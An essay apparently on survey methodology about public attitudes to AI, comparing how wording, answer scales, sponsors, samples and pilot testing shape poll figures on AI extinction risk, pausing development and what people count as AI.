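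Asking each person about only some of the challenges makes the results less precise. If all 2,000 people had rated every challenge, the margins of error would be almost 40% smaller. Only about 256 people were asked about both challenges in any given pair, such as value alignment and critical failures, so comparisons rely mostly on ratings from different people. Question order also affects the ratings, because a person who has just called self-driving cars "very important" can't rate autonomous weapons any higher if they come next. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly over the list but doesn't remove it.

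The descriptions involve a similar trade-off. They give all respondents the same information, and without them many in 2018 would have been guessing at what an autonomous weapon was. But the answers then reflect both the description and the respondent's own opinion. Researchers did not need descriptions because they already knew the subject.

Rating each challenge separately also lets respondents call every challenge important without choosing among them. About three-quarters or more of the public rated each of the 13 at least somewhat important. Those answers may be sincere, but governments have limited time and money, and the ratings give little idea of which challenges people would put first.

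*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 1 to 7. The proposals varied in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint, so the ratings alone would suggest that people liked nearly every option. When they had to choose, however, people picked proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation, a difference about four times as large as for the other two features.

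The same method would work for the 13 challenges. Respondents shown value alignment and critical failures, for example, would have to decide which mattered more. If 2,000 people each compared five random pairs, each challenge would appear in about 1,500 comparisons, and the share in which respondents chose it would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

Asking people to choose between challenges also has drawbacks. It doesn't measure their overall level of concern, so the challenge that ranks last might still alarm nearly everyone, and people with no preference have to invent one. Asking about the level of concern as well, as Lundgren and Tallberg did, avoids the first problem but makes the survey longer.

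### What newer surveys ask

Lundgren and Tallberg also addressed the uneven descriptions. They asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and introduced each area with both benefits and risks. For policing, the benefits were better crime detection and faster emergency response, and the risks were surveillance and bias. They covered only three areas rather than 13, but respondents could weigh them on similar terms.

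Their study also separates tech companies from governments. The 2018 question combined them in one phrase, so a person who wanted strict laws and a person who wanted companies to regulate themselves could both answer "very important". When the choice was explicit, people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. For AI in the workplace, there was no clear preference overall. The high ratings of 2018 may therefore conceal disagreement about who should manage these challenges.

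Surveys can also let people describe their concerns in their own words instead of giving them a list. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of over 10,000 Americans, includes people's own reasons for calling AI unsafe. The main ones were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. The 2018 list covers misuse well, under cyber attacks and digital manipulation, but has almost nothing on inaccurate information, which few Americans had received from a chatbot at the time. Its digital manipulation item is about people who spread falsehoods on purpose, and only the item on medical diagnosis is about AI making factual mistakes.

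A fixed list can only measure concerns that its designers thought of. Open questions avoid this, but respondents tend to mention what they have recently encountered, so unfamiliar dangers will rarely come up. Lists remain common, and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll used one as recently as October 2026.

The 2018 list omits several problems that would belong on one today. It covers hiring and job loss but not software that supervises people at work, which Lundgren and Tallberg mention as a source of concern. It also omits chatbots as companions for lonely people or children, the use of copyrighted work to train AI, data centers' electricity use, and AI that helps someone make a biological weapon.

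A list like this is fairly easy to extend when each respondent rates only a random subset of it. If five challenges were added to the 13 and each respondent still rated five, about 556 people would rate each challenge instead of 769, and the margin of error for its importance rating would rise only from about 0.05 to 0.06.

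## Why polls on AI danger give different figures

In September and October 2026, three pollsters asked American adults about the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and the headline figures ranged from 33% to 73%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In a Politico poll by the London firm Public First, 63% saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives the share in that poll who saw little or no risk. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

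| Poll | What people judged | Answers | Dates | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Their concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Published September 30 | US adults |
| Politico/Public First | The risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults online |
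| ABC/Post/Ipsos | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, as one of several risks | High 33% | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults from a probability panel (half of them for some questions) |

### Worry, possibility, probability and priority

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about what AI "could potentially" do, so a person who considers extinction very unlikely can still honestly answer "very concerned". Public First and Ipsos asked about the size of a risk, but "significant" and "high" don't correspond to any particular probability. Some people call a risk high only if the event will probably happen, while others also consider how bad it would be and would call a 5% chance of a plane crash extremely high.

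Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10%. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger has given a slightly higher figure for the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. This person would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and Public First that the risk was significant, and they might tell Ipsos that it was high. But if a pollster asked whether extinction was likely, they would have to say no. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called it likely in May and June 2026.

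The headline figures also combine different numbers of answers. The 73% combines the top two answers and the 63% combines the top three. If we drop the weakest answer from each sum, 38% were very concerned and 37% saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction, which is close to the 33% who saw a high risk. The difference between 37% and 33% is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 3 points, or 3.6 if Ipsos asked half its sample. So these polls may all show that about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and differ mainly in how they count people with milder worries. However, grouping "significant" with "almost certain", which only 17% chose, is a judgment call.

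People may also use a question about concern to express how they feel about AI in general. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about concern over AI without mentioning human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. In September, when the question was about survival, 38% were again very concerned. The match could be a coincidence, but people who dislike AI may well choose "very concerned" whatever consequence the pollster names.

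Questions about whether something could happen tend to produce high figures because only people who rule it out should answer no. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). A threat to civilization also covers many disasters that most people would survive.

Questions about priorities can produce very low figures. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% called extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2% both called extinction likely and named AI. Jain's title says the 25% "don't care", which goes too far, because someone who fears extinction in 50 years and eviction next month has good reason to name housing costs first.

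Giving people a list of answers can also raise the share who name AI. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,450 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. The figure for climate change was lower with the list, at 38% compared with 58% unprompted. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it listed but then find it plausible, or may worry that mentioning it looks silly. Neither format measures how likely people think extinction is. For example, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to select up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction", and a person who considers extinction almost impossible can still pick three.

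The autumn polls differed in timing and sampling as well as wording, so the contrast between them suggests a wording effect but doesn't prove one. Public First interviewed people just after an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over the danger of AI and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Ipsos interviewed people about a month later. Ipsos used a probability panel, Public First surveyed people online, and Quinnipiac often uses the telephone. For a May 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random numbers, and people may be less willing to admit an extreme fear aloud.

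Public First also asked its questions in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain on the same three days. According to IRTAFAX's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. The six countries' figures for the same question were thus within 10 points of one another, while three American polls with different questions were 40 points apart. This is decent indirect evidence that the question and the way of counting answers strongly affect the results, although Public First's surveys in the six countries were presumably more alike than polls by rival firms would be.

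### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Poll results from the same weeks differ just as much on what to do about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) each describe a national poll on this question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) also gives the share of respondents who didn't know how to answer Politico's question.

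| Poll | Choice offered | Answers | Dates | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | Good 55%, bad 13%, unsure or no answer 32% | Four days ending September 20 | 1,277 adults online |
| Politico/Public First | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce the risks, or continue because of the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults online |
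| CBS News/YouGov | Options that included slowing AI and stopping it completely | Preference for slowing, with "very few" for a complete stop | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for US AI companies | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% | Published September 30 | US adults |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Reported October 8 | US adults |

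Support for halting AI development thus ranges from "very few" to 48%. A complete stop sounds permanent and covers every kind of AI, including tools that people like. Quinnipiac's version applied only to powerful systems and would end once someone could evaluate them. Public First used the milder word "pause" and, unlike Quinnipiac, left out the option of slowing down. People who wanted slower development therefore had to choose between pausing, continuing and "don't know". If opinion was the same in both polls, and everyone who would choose "stop" would also choose "pause", about four in ten of the people who preferred slowing must have moved to a pause when they couldn't choose it:

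$$\frac{48-30}{47}\approx 0.38$$

The pause option also combines two opinions. Someone who thinks AI is not nearly good enough yet, but is too dangerous to develop further, agrees with only half of it.

The polls also differ in how they handle undecided people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% took neither side, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, and "about right" is an easy choice for someone with no strong view. Among people who favored one direction, 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought a slowdown would be good, and 89% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast rather than too slow. This gap is much smaller than the gap in the share of undecided people. The comparable figure in Politico's poll is 61%, probably because a pause is more drastic and the question gave a reason to support the alternative.

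Pollsters can also make people choose between two goals. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of other countries, and 73% chose safety and responsibility, compared with 23% who chose staying ahead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

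CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but also that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Because many people want both, a question that makes them choose is useful for showing which they care about more. The result depends, however, on how attractive each option sounds. Few people will reject developing AI "safely and responsibly", and a country might do that and still stay ahead. By contrast, IRTAFAX reports that in Politico's poll nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

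Some experimental evidence suggests that direct trade-off questions exaggerate the preference for safety. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment with pairs of proposals, safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points, compared with 50 points for safety over staying ahead in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the experiment's respondents came from seven countries and had other features of each proposal to consider. But a preference can look much stronger when it is the only thing people have to decide than when it is one consideration among several.

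Sometimes a question presents as a drawback something many respondents want. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the same poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so for them the phrase was another reason to say yes.

### Four groups, one statement

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several surveys have since used this exact sentence, so their results can be compared more closely than those of the autumn polls. Rethink Priorities (2023) reports one of these surveys, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report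 three others, including their own.

| Group | When | Number of people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters, YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on AI extinction, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The two national polls were only a month apart but differ by 11 points. The answer options may explain much of this. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. If the neutral people had been forced to take a side and had split like everyone else, agreement would have been

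$$\frac{59}{59+26}\approx 69\%$$

which almost matches the other poll. A scale without a middle option could therefore produce nearly the whole difference.

The samples could also explain some of the difference, since one poll covered voters and the other covered all adults. Rethink Priorities expected the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, who are less likely to vote than older people, and the Harvard undergraduates fit that pattern. On Politico's question about a pause, 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters didn't know, according to The Blaze, compared with 22% of all adults. People who had voted for neither must have been unsure much more often, and a poll of voters leaves many of them out.

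The sample can matter a lot even when the wording stays the same. The two Harvard groups, the undergraduates and the audience at the talk, were 53 points apart. Neither group is representative of the country, and they were asked two years apart, during which AI advanced, but only a very clumsy change in wording would have an effect that large.

### Agreeing with whatever comes up

All these surveys asked people to respond to a statement. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections. Survey researchers call this acquiescence.

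A classic experiment by Schuman and Presser shows the size of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. They asked one random group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. They asked another group the reverse, and about 57% agreed. These figures add up to about 117%, so at least one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

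If a share $a$ of respondents agrees with anything and a share $p$ of the rest actually holds the view, the poll will report

$$\text{agreement}=a+(1-a)\,p$$

If $a$ is 10%, the 59% from Rethink Priorities would mean that about 54% of the other respondents agreed with the statement on extinction risk. If $a$ is one in six, that share would be about 51%.

Rethink Priorities asked respondents both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, randomizing which question came first and whether the positive answers were at the top or bottom of the scale. 59% agreed and 58% supported it. The support question got more neutral answers (18%, compared with 12%) and fewer negative ones (22%, compared with 26%), perhaps because "oppose" sounds harsher than "disagree". The similar levels of approval don't rule out acquiescence, because both questions present the same statement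 for approval. The same people also answered both questions, and those who had agreed once may have wanted to be consistent.

Acquiescence could also explain why more than 80% of Americans agreed with each version of the 2018 statement on careful management, but so could a sincere preference for caution. To distinguish the two, a pollster would need to give another random group the opposite statement, such as that companies should develop AI without special precautions. If far more than a fifth agreed, acquiescence would have inflated the original figure.

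Agreement with a statement is also a poor measure of how much the subject worries people. In the same Rethink Priorities poll that found majority support for making extinction risk a global priority, an estimated 68% of the public worried about AI's negative effects in daily life "only a little bit" or less. The researchers caution that people who support the statement may not support specific policies to carry it out.

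### What people read before they answer

The text before or within a question can also influence answers. In the 2018 experiment on an AI arms race, a rare direct test of this effect, fairly alarming text about the race raised opposition to military AI investment by only six points. Even so, a shift of that size can turn a 48% minority into a majority.

People who know little about AI may be easier to persuade. Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Before and after it, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was. The 89 people who answered both times also heard a longer conversation that included counterarguments. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none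 of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

This was not a controlled experiment. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to be persuaded. An hour-long event also exposes people to much more than a poll's introductory paragraph does. Still, most people in a national sample are more like the newcomers than the experts, and they answer a poll seconds after reading its introduction.

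Some questions include an argument for one answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, for instance by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples give people who have never considered the matter a reason to say yes, and the question mentions no benefits or safeguards. It also covers very different dangers, so the 63% includes both people who fear biological weapons and people who fear blackmail.

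Conditions can have a similar effect. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Even an optimist who expects proper safeguards can agree with that. Quoted without the condition, the figure is misleading because it appears to describe what people expect to happen. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates.

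### Polls by groups with a position

Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute are advocacy groups, as is the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll with 70% agreement. Critics of such polls usually say that the sponsor wants a particular result and writes questions that lead respondents to it. The sponsor can also choose which topics to ask about and which answers to publicize. The 2.19-point margin of error that Demand Progress gives for its adult sample doesn't account for any of these biases.

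Sponsors can reply that anyone can inspect their methods. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) links to full results and breakdowns by group for its polls of battleground states and districts. The institute says it weighted its state sample by traits such as age, education and 2024 vote, and by whether people passed attention checks. Publishing the questions lets critics judge the wording, but neither publication nor weighting can correct for a leading question.

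A better defense of sponsored polls is that independent pollsters often get similar results. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This is only a rough check, because the questions differ and were asked three years apart, but it makes it unlikely that the sponsor's wording alone created the preference for slower development.

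Independent pollsters sometimes write unbalanced questions too. Neither Reuters/Ipsos nor Fox News campaigns for AI regulation, but both asked trade-off questions that worded the cautious side very attractively. It therefore makes more sense to judge a poll by its questions than by its sponsor, although a sponsor with a cause has more reason to leave an inconvenient result unpublished.

### Twelve percent of people and a 9% chance

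Two accurate figures about the same outcome may not be comparable. In 2018, 12% of Americans chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" from a list of five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence and a "don't know" option. In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers instead divided a 100% probability among five similar outcomes, and gave the worst one 9% on average.

The 12% and the 9% don't show that the public was slightly more pessimistic than the researchers, because they measure different things. The 12% is the share of Americans who expected the worst outcome, while the 9% is the average probability researchers gave it. If every American had also given it a 9% chance, nobody would have had reason to choose it as the outcome they expected, and the survey would have reported 0%.

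To see how little the 12% reveals about probabilities, assume that everyone chose the outcome they considered most likely, and set aside the people who didn't know. With five outcomes to choose from, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 20%. If the 12% who chose the worst outcome gave it only that much and everyone else gave it none, the public's mean would be about 2%. At the other extreme, the 12% could have been certain of it, while everyone else gave it just under 50% and thought another outcome slightly more likely. The mean would then be

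$$0.12\times 100\%+0.88\times 50\%=56\%$$

So the same 12% is compatible with a public much less worried than the researchers or far more worried.

The average of the researchers' estimates also doesn't show how much they varied. In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares give the mean as 16.2% and the median as 5%, which implies that a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up.

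Someone with the individual answers from 2016 could make a fairer comparison by counting how many researchers gave the worst outcome a higher probability than any other. That would give a share of people, like the public's 12%, though the two groups read different definitions of high-level machine intelligence. The public's answers can't be converted into probabilities, because people who picked one outcome from a list didn't say how likely they thought it was.

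## What pilot surveys can and cannot show

In a pilot survey, a small group fills in the questionnaire much as respondents will in the main survey, and researchers check the answers for signs of problems. They can find many faulty questions this way while they can still change anything, including the wording, the answer scale and how they recruit people.

In a cognitive interview, an interviewer goes through the questions with one person and asks what they took each one to mean and how they arrived at their answer. A soft launch is the start of the main survey. The pollster sends the finished questionnaire to perhaps a hundred people, checks that nobody gets stuck, and then invites everyone else. If nothing has to change, the early answers count toward the results.

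A first wave is a full survey that researchers later repeat. For example, Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a November 2022 survey of over 4,000 British adults. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) covers eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from that survey. Researchers could not correct a fault in a question about one of those six uses without spoiling the comparison.

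Researchers seem to test their questions less often than they should. Tahaei and colleagues found that 38 of the 44 papers they reviewed reported no testing of study materials before data collection. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) write in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?* that a detailed conversation with respondents is widely recognized as the best test of understanding, but that researchers rarely hold one because it takes so much time.

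### Signs of trouble

The easiest thing to measure in a pilot is how long the survey takes, but a few very long times can distort the mean. In 2018, the median respondent finished in 13 minutes, but GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a mean of 105 minutes, presumably because some people left the page open and came back much later. In a pilot of 100, one person who takes a whole day adds 14 minutes to the mean.

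A pilot also shows which questions many people can't answer. About a quarter of respondents in 2018 didn't answer a question about job creation and job loss, and a similar share couldn't rate AI research in the United States or China. A small pilot would reveal rates that high while researchers could still reword or drop the questions. It would also reveal heavy use of the middle of a scale. If 100 people each rate five global risks, the researchers get 500 answers, enough to see whether suspiciously many are "equally likely as unlikely".

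Misunderstandings are harder to see, because a respondent who thinks high-level machine intelligence means a talking robot can enter 70% just like someone who has read the definition closely. In the question about jobs, for example, YouGov randomly gave respondents a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, and GovAI found no significant difference between the four groups' answers. People may have expected the same balance of jobs in every period, or they may have ignored the period. Asking ten people to explain their answers might show which, but surveying more people wouldn't.

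### A pilot of 100 people

Suppose Zhang and Dafoe had piloted their 2018 questionnaire with 100 people drawn at random from the same population. About 95% of such pilots would have produced figures in the ranges below.

| Result | Main survey, 2018 | Pilot of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI, robots or both require careful management | 82% | 75% to 90% |
| Support developing AI | 41% | 31% to 51% |
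| Gave no forecast for ten years ahead | 13% | 6% to 20% |
| Mean forecast for ten years ahead | 54% | 48% to 60% |
| Extra share who choose Google Search when asked about "automation" instead of "AI" | 17 points | −11 to 44 points |

The pilot would have shown that a large majority wanted careful management, but not whether a third or half of Americans supported developing AI. The questionnaire splits respondents among four terms, so only about 25 people would have read the "automation" version and 25 the "AI" version. The margin of error for comparing the two would be about 27 points, so the pilot would probably have missed a large effect. A pilot of this size also can't reliably detect a question-order effect of less than about 20 points, even with only two orders and 50 people for each, so it makes more sense to randomize the order in the main survey.

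A small pilot is more useful for choosing the size of the main sample. To estimate an average with a margin of error $m$, a pollster needs roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

respondents, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers. For the ten-year forecast, $s$ was about 28 points, so a margin of 2 points takes about 750 people. A pilot of 100 would estimate $s$ imperfectly and might suggest anything from about 580 to 1,020, but that is close enough for planning a budget. For percentages, the pollster doesn't need a pilot at all, because the margin can't be wider than it is at 50%.

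Pilots are also much better at finding faults than at measuring opinions, since one clear case can be enough to expose a fault. If a share $q$ of people stumble over a question, the chance that at least one of $n$ people will do so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a problem affects one person in five, a pilot survey of 15 people has a 96% chance of including at least one person affected. The chance is only 54% if the problem affects one in 20, but a pilot of 100 people would almost certainly include someone affected. Someone still has to notice the problem, which is easier in an interview than in a table of percentages.

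The US government's survey of businesses shows the difference between finding a fault in a question and measuring its effect. For two years, the survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* describes a plan to test new questions in early 2025, including some on AI use outside production. The plan provides for two rounds of up to 15 interviews of at most 45 minutes each, with time between rounds to revise the questions.

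In November 2025, the bureau changed the regular question to cover "any of its business functions". The share of firms using AI immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Thirty interviews could reveal that firms don't count marketing as production, but only a large survey could show that omissions of this kind had lowered the measured share by about seven percentage points.

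### Two pilots on Americans and others

The Mechanical Turk pilot ran for two days in July 2017, 11 months before the main survey. It seems to have worked well as a trial of the timeline question, because people gave usable probabilities and the medians rose for dates further in the future. Zhang and Dafoe later used it as evidence that the definition didn't explain the gap between the public and the researchers.

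The pilot has other weaknesses besides the doubt about which definition people read. The Center for the Governance of AI gives no sample size and doesn't mention weighting. The answer format is also unclear, because none of the medians (44%, 62% and 83%) is the midpoint of a range on the 2018 scale. Either people in the pilot could enter any number, or the medians are imputed, like the 54% in the main survey. If people could enter any number, the two surveys differed in format as well as in definition and sample.

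Tahaei and colleagues ran their pilot in July and August 2023 for a more typical purpose, which was to see what goes wrong when researchers ask people in different countries about the benefits and risks of AI. First, five experts reviewed the questions, and the team discussed the questions with people who had lived in countries the team didn't know well. Six people and then another five tried the survey. The team then recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with 50 each from Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each received $5 for a survey that took 22 minutes on average.

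The team used the word "story" to ask what people had heard about AI, but the conversations showed that in Japan it could mean either a factual event or gossip. In the larger pilot, Tahaei and colleagues threw out six responses for failed attention checks and another 12 that they judged to be written by AI or copied from the internet. Some people answered in other languages although the survey was in English. The team had hoped to recruit in more than 30 countries, but Prolific couldn't supply enough people in many of them.

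None of the remaining 282 participants said they had never heard of AI. Seven months earlier, 15% of American adults had told Pew that they had heard or read nothing at all about it. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and chatbots were spreading quickly at the time. Still, the pilot can't show how people who have never heard of AI would handle its questions, because it included none.

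### What people already think AI is

Before writing a definition, a survey designer needs to know what people think the word means without one. The 2018 split ballot on technology terms shows how people understood four words. All ten technologies in it use AI or machine learning. The results below are from the Center for the Governance of AI's tables.

| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
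|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

People mostly associated AI with machines that talk or steer themselves, and much less with software that works in the background. The term made a significant difference for all ten technologies except social robots.

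GovAI suggests that people may have been inattentive, may not have known how these products work, or may stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. Inattention played a part. Only 68% of those asked about robotics chose industrial robots, even though the name includes the word "robots". People who rushed also chose fewer items. In GovAI's regression, each minute below the median time was associated with about 0.3 fewer items, while taking longer than the median made almost no difference.

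So the 36% for Google Search is probably too low. If about a third of people fail to choose even obvious items, the figure among everyone else might be a little over half. But YouGov listed the technologies in random order, so inattention can't explain why the same respondents chose virtual assistants so much more often than Google Search.

If a survey asks about "AI" without defining it, many respondents will judge robots and talking assistants and leave out the search engine they use every day. If the designer wants them to consider search engines too, the definition has to say so. Zhang and Dafoe defined AI later in the questionnaire, as computer systems that "perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence". They added five examples, chosen at random for each respondent from a list of 14 that included translation and spam filters. They had to ask what the terms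 covered before giving this definition, because the examples would have given away the answers, so the results came too late to improve it. A pilot that asked 100 people about the term "AI" alone would have been large enough to show in time that fewer people count Google Search as AI than virtual assistants.

The polling company Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. It first tested its definition in cognitive interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One draft definition, "AI enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking", confused people more than it helped them. The 2018 definition is nearly the same, so it may have confused people too. Gallup's final version names common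 uses, such as writing text and creating images, and tools that people in each country know.

When interviewers asked what AI meant, people generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. In 2018, Americans thought first of robots and voice assistants. The two studies covered different countries, but popular ideas of AI have very likely changed, so a survey designer can't rely on old tests.

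The interviews also led Gallup to change its answer options. It had asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, and an Indian participant replied that she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others were hopeful for themselves but worried about young people looking for work. Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. It also split up the "daily" use option, because people who used AI once a day had quite different habits and feelings from those who used it many times a day.

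Lau and Nugroho interviewed about 12 people per country, so they can't tell how common any of these reactions are. Comparing countries is also difficult because people from different cultures may respond differently to the interview itself, as Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Cognitive interviewing* warns. For example, if nobody in one country complains about a question, the participants there may be too polite to criticize it.

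National statistics offices have run into similar problems. In 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, brought some of them together with other experts to work out how household surveys should measure AI use. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" often fail, because people aren't sure what counts or don't know that a product they use contains AI. It recommends asking about specific activities, such as generating an image, or about areas of life, such as education.

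People recognize activities easily, but a list of them soon goes out of date. Areas of life change less, but people may not connect a particular tool with them. The group wanted more cognitive testing before choosing between the two options, and ITU's wider expert group then encouraged countries to do this testing. The British survey repeated in November 2024 similarly asks about specific uses because, as NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains, people's views depend on the application.

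### Can a cheap sample stand in for the country?

Pilots usually rely on cheap online samples, so their results may not be a reliable first estimate of public opinion. The Sentience Institute tested this with its AIMS survey in November and December 2024. It gave the same questions to 1,099 American adults from Ipsos and other commercial panels, and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results.

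The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, compared with about 5% expected by chance. With samples this large, even a difference of around four points is significant, so many of the gaps may be modest. Others were larger, such as the gap in support for a ban on developing sentient AI, which was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample.

The Prolific respondents matched the country well on age and sex, but they were much more familiar with AI. About 64% reported having a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. They were also more liberal and better educated. Only 0.7% had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample, so a pilot of 100 people from Prolific would include about one such person instead of ten.

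The choice of sample matters even for a pilot that only tests questions. When asked whether sentient AI already exists, 25% of the Prolific sample were not sure, compared with 38% of the Ipsos sample. A designer who piloted the question on Prolific would therefore expect too few undecided answers, and might also miss wording that confuses people with less schooling or less experience of AI.

The obvious remedy is to adjust for these traits, but it doesn't work here. Pauketat and colleagues split the gaps between the samples into a part that the measured traits explain and a part that they don't. On an index of how much of a mind people attribute to AI, the Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample 40.6. The split was

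$$45.6-40.6=-2.2+7.2$$

where −2.2 is the part explained by traits such as age, income, politics and experience with AI. The minus sign means that, given those traits, the Prolific sample should have scored 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample. It actually scored 5 points lower, so the unexplained part is larger than the whole gap. The traits also pointed in the wrong direction for three of the other five indexes. They explained 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 8% of the gap in caution about sentient AI.

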